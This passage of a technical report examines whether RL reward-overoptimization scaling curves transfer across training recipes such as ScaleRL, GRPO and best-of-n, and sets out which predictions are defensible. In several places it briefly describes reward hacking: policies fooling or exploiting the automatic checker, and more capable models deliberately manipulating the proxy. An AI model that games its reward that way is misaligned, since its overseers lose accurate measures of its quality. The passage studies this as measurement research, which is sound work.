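The effect of a setting also depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in the ScaleRL recipe, all the ceilings fell within the margin of error, including those of the runs without 32-bit precision and with DAPO's loss. Going back to DAPO lowered only the steepness, from 2.01 to 1.77. But on Scout, the larger model, 32-bit precision helped again. Some GSPO runs suddenly got worse, and restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the 8-billion-parameter runs but not the ones on Scout. A transfer test at one model size, with one set of other settings, could therefore miss a difference that appears in the large run.

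Short runs can rank two recipes in the wrong order. Smaller batches looked better early on, but larger ones overtook them later. The team could make the same mistake if it compares recipes by their gold reward at a small KL distance.

### Pass rates and gold reward

ScaleRL's success is evidence that curves can be predicted within a recipe when they measure something close to what training optimizes. The checker that assigned rewards in training also scored the held-out problems, so there was no separate gold standard. If a policy learned to fool the checker on both the training and held-out problems, its score would rise as if it had improved.

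The horizontal axis also differs. A curve plotted against GPU-hours depends on how fast the hardware runs, how far each update moves the policy, and how much the policy gains by moving. One of ScaleRL's main efficiency gains came from PipelineRL, which generates answers and trains at the same time so that processors spend less time idle. This would shift a curve plotted against GPU-hours even if every policy stayed the same, but not one plotted against KL distance.

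In the runs with smaller batches, results on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set kept rising, which is close to a proxy–gold gap. This did not happen with larger batches. The difference suggests that an update setting such as batch size can change how the optimized score relates to a broader measure of quality, although stagnation is milder than the fall in gold reward that defines overoptimization.

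### Different formulas, same data

Later work gives more reason to doubt extrapolations from compute curves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that a sigmoid fit gives a reliable estimate of the ceiling only when the run is long enough for the reward to level off. It uses a log-linear fit instead, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the reward.

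Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two formulas. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, once on 48,000 math problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

The sigmoid and log-linear formulas often fit the first 200 steps almost equally well. For the math-only run on the AIME 2024 competition problems, R² was 0.981 for the sigmoid and 0.982 for the log-linear fit. Their predictions for later steps diverged. The math-only run followed the log-linear prediction more closely, but the run with added coding problems leveled off, so the log-linear fit overpredicted and the sigmoid did better on average. Predictions were accurate for math benchmarks but much less reliable for coding and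 planning.

The early data did little to determine some of the fitted ceilings. On MATH500, a set of math problems, and on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the sigmoids for the math-only run had a ceiling of 1.0, the highest value the fit allowed. On LiveCodeBench, the fitted curve reached half of its gain only after more than a million GPU-hours.

Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas are close approximations over a short stretch of the curve, with an error that shrinks with the square of the stretch's length. Either formula should therefore fit well over a short range, and a good fit there is no reason to trust it further out. The same caution applies to d(α − β log d). If adding some coding problems can change which formula predicts a run, a new algorithm could change the form of the gold curve as well as its coefficients.

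Outside language models, the evidence for general laws is weaker still. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits laws for performance, model size and the best hyperparameters in Craftax, a survival game. The fits are accurate, but the best performance for a given amount of compute doesn't follow one log-linear law throughout training, and the paper argues against such laws for arbitrary environments. It also treats the best hyperparameters as a function of compute. If that carries over to language models, a well-tuned large run will have different hyperparameters from the small runs used to predict it, even when the algorithm is the same.

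### Recipes of large runs

The PPO runs behind the original curves have little in common with a recent large run except the missing KL penalty.

| | PPO runs of 2022 | ScaleRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm | PPO with a value function | CISPO loss, no value function |
| KL penalty coefficient (λ) | 0, except in one experiment | 0 |
| Batch size | 256 | 768, or 2,048 in the longest run |
| Policy | 1.2 billion parameters, with some runs at 6 billion | 8 billion parameters, and Scout |
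| Source of reward | Learned proxy | Automatic checker |
| Measure of success | Gold reward model | Pass rate on held-out problems |

The longest ScaleRL run took 7,400 steps with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Khatri and colleagues left out the KL penalty partly because the developers of other large models, such as Magistral and MiniMax-M1, had done so. ProRL, a long run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, did use KL regularization and took about 2,000 steps with a batch size of 64.

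These recipes also differ from one another. Khatri and colleagues reproduced four of them to compare with ScaleRL. The DeepSeek recipe used GRPO with a clipping range of 0.2 in both directions and made eight updates on each batch of answers. The DAPO recipe raised the upper limit to 0.26 and weighted answers differently. The Magistral recipe was similar to DAPO but generated answers while training continued. The MiniMax recipe used CISPO and 32-bit precision in the final layer. The team would need to test whether a curve from one of these recipes transfers to another before applying it there.

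The source of reward may matter more than all of these settings. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, for 100,000 GPU-hours without a learned reward model, so the run had no proxy of the kind used in the original curves. The policy in such a run can still exploit mistakes in the checker that scores its answers. Those mistakes don't resemble the errors of a model trained on human preferences, so α and β fitted with a learned proxy don't describe them. The old curve is relevant only to the parts of a large run that optimize a learned proxy, such as training on open-ended writing.

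Outsiders often can't make the comparison for closed models. OpenAI released no details of how it trained its first reasoning models, the o1 series, and Khatri and colleagues note that it then increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. To place such a run on an old curve, an outsider would need to know at least its algorithm, λ, KL distance, and the size and training data of any reward model. Meta has published a curve for its Muse Spark model, which Cheng and colleagues describe as showing training scores that rise log-linearly with the number of steps. But training directly optimizes that score, so the curve would look equally good if gold reward had started to fall.

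### The case for transfer

The strongest argument for transfer is that the coefficients behaved regularly in the original experiments. Gao and colleagues found that α was stable across proxy sizes and that β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its size, so they could predict the gold reward of runs with different proxies. The gold curves also peaked at similar distances for two policy sizes and overlapped under different λ. They mention visually similar results on WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which a model answers questions with the help of a web browser. If α and β mostly reflect how good the proxy is, a moderate change of recipe might leave them nearly unchanged.

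However, all of this evidence comes from PPO with mostly default settings. It shows that the coefficients change smoothly with model size, which doesn't imply that they stay the same under a different algorithm. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, even the formula differed between PPO and best-of-n.

A smooth trend can also give absurd predictions outside its range. Suppose α is 1.0 and β falls by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in proxy size, from 0.5 at 30 million parameters to 0.3 at 3 billion. The peak then moves from 7.4 to 106 nats. At 30 billion parameters, β would be 0.2 and the peak would be at almost 3,000 nats, where gold reward would be 11 standard deviations above the reference policy. If β were 0.25 instead, the peak would be at about 400 nats. Even with the same recipe, extending the trend tenfold leaves the location of the peak very uncertain.

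Large runs may also replace the proxy partway through, after collecting new preference data. Gao and colleagues work out what this would do if α and β stayed the same for each new proxy and the distances d from successive rounds simply added up. Each of k rounds covers a distance d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which adds up to

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With two rounds, the distance d at the peak and the gold reward there both double. The example curve would peak at a KL divergence of 80 nats instead of 20, with a gold reward of 3.59. This large benefit depends on two untested assumptions, and Gao and colleagues say further research is needed to determine how well they hold.

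They also advise caution in extrapolating their results to more capable models. Their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. A policy that could do so might cause a sudden drop in gold reward that a smooth curve fitted to weaker models would not predict. More small runs can't rule this out, so it's worth measuring gold reward during the large run even if the transfer test succeeds.

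### Which predictions are defensible

The table assumes that the proxy, gold model, prompts and reference policy stay the same except where the first column changes them.

| Change | What the old curve can predict | What the team should check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More steps with the same recipe | Gold reward somewhat beyond the fitted range | Whether the fit predicted held-out points at larger distances |
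| λ only, with the same form of penalty | Gold reward at each KL distance | Where the run settles, and whether the gold curves overlap at a few distances |
| Learning rate, batch size or epochs | A first guess at the peak | Gold reward past the peak, with several seeds |
| PPO to RLOO, with the penalty in the reward | A first guess at the peak | A full transfer test |
| PPO to standard GRPO | That gold reward may rise and then fall, but not where | A full transfer test, with the form of the KL penalty tested separately |
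| PPO to best-of-n | Roughly how gold reward relates to proxy reward | The new curve, fitted with the best-of-n formula |
| Larger proxy | β for sizes between those already tested | At least one run with the new proxy |
| Larger policy | A peak at a similar KL distance, for increases of up to about fivefold | Gold reward at a second policy size |
| Frontier run with a new algorithm and new settings | No numbers without a transfer test at two or more model sizes | Gold reward at checkpoints during the run |
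| Learned proxy to automatic checker | Nothing | Whether accepted answers are really correct |
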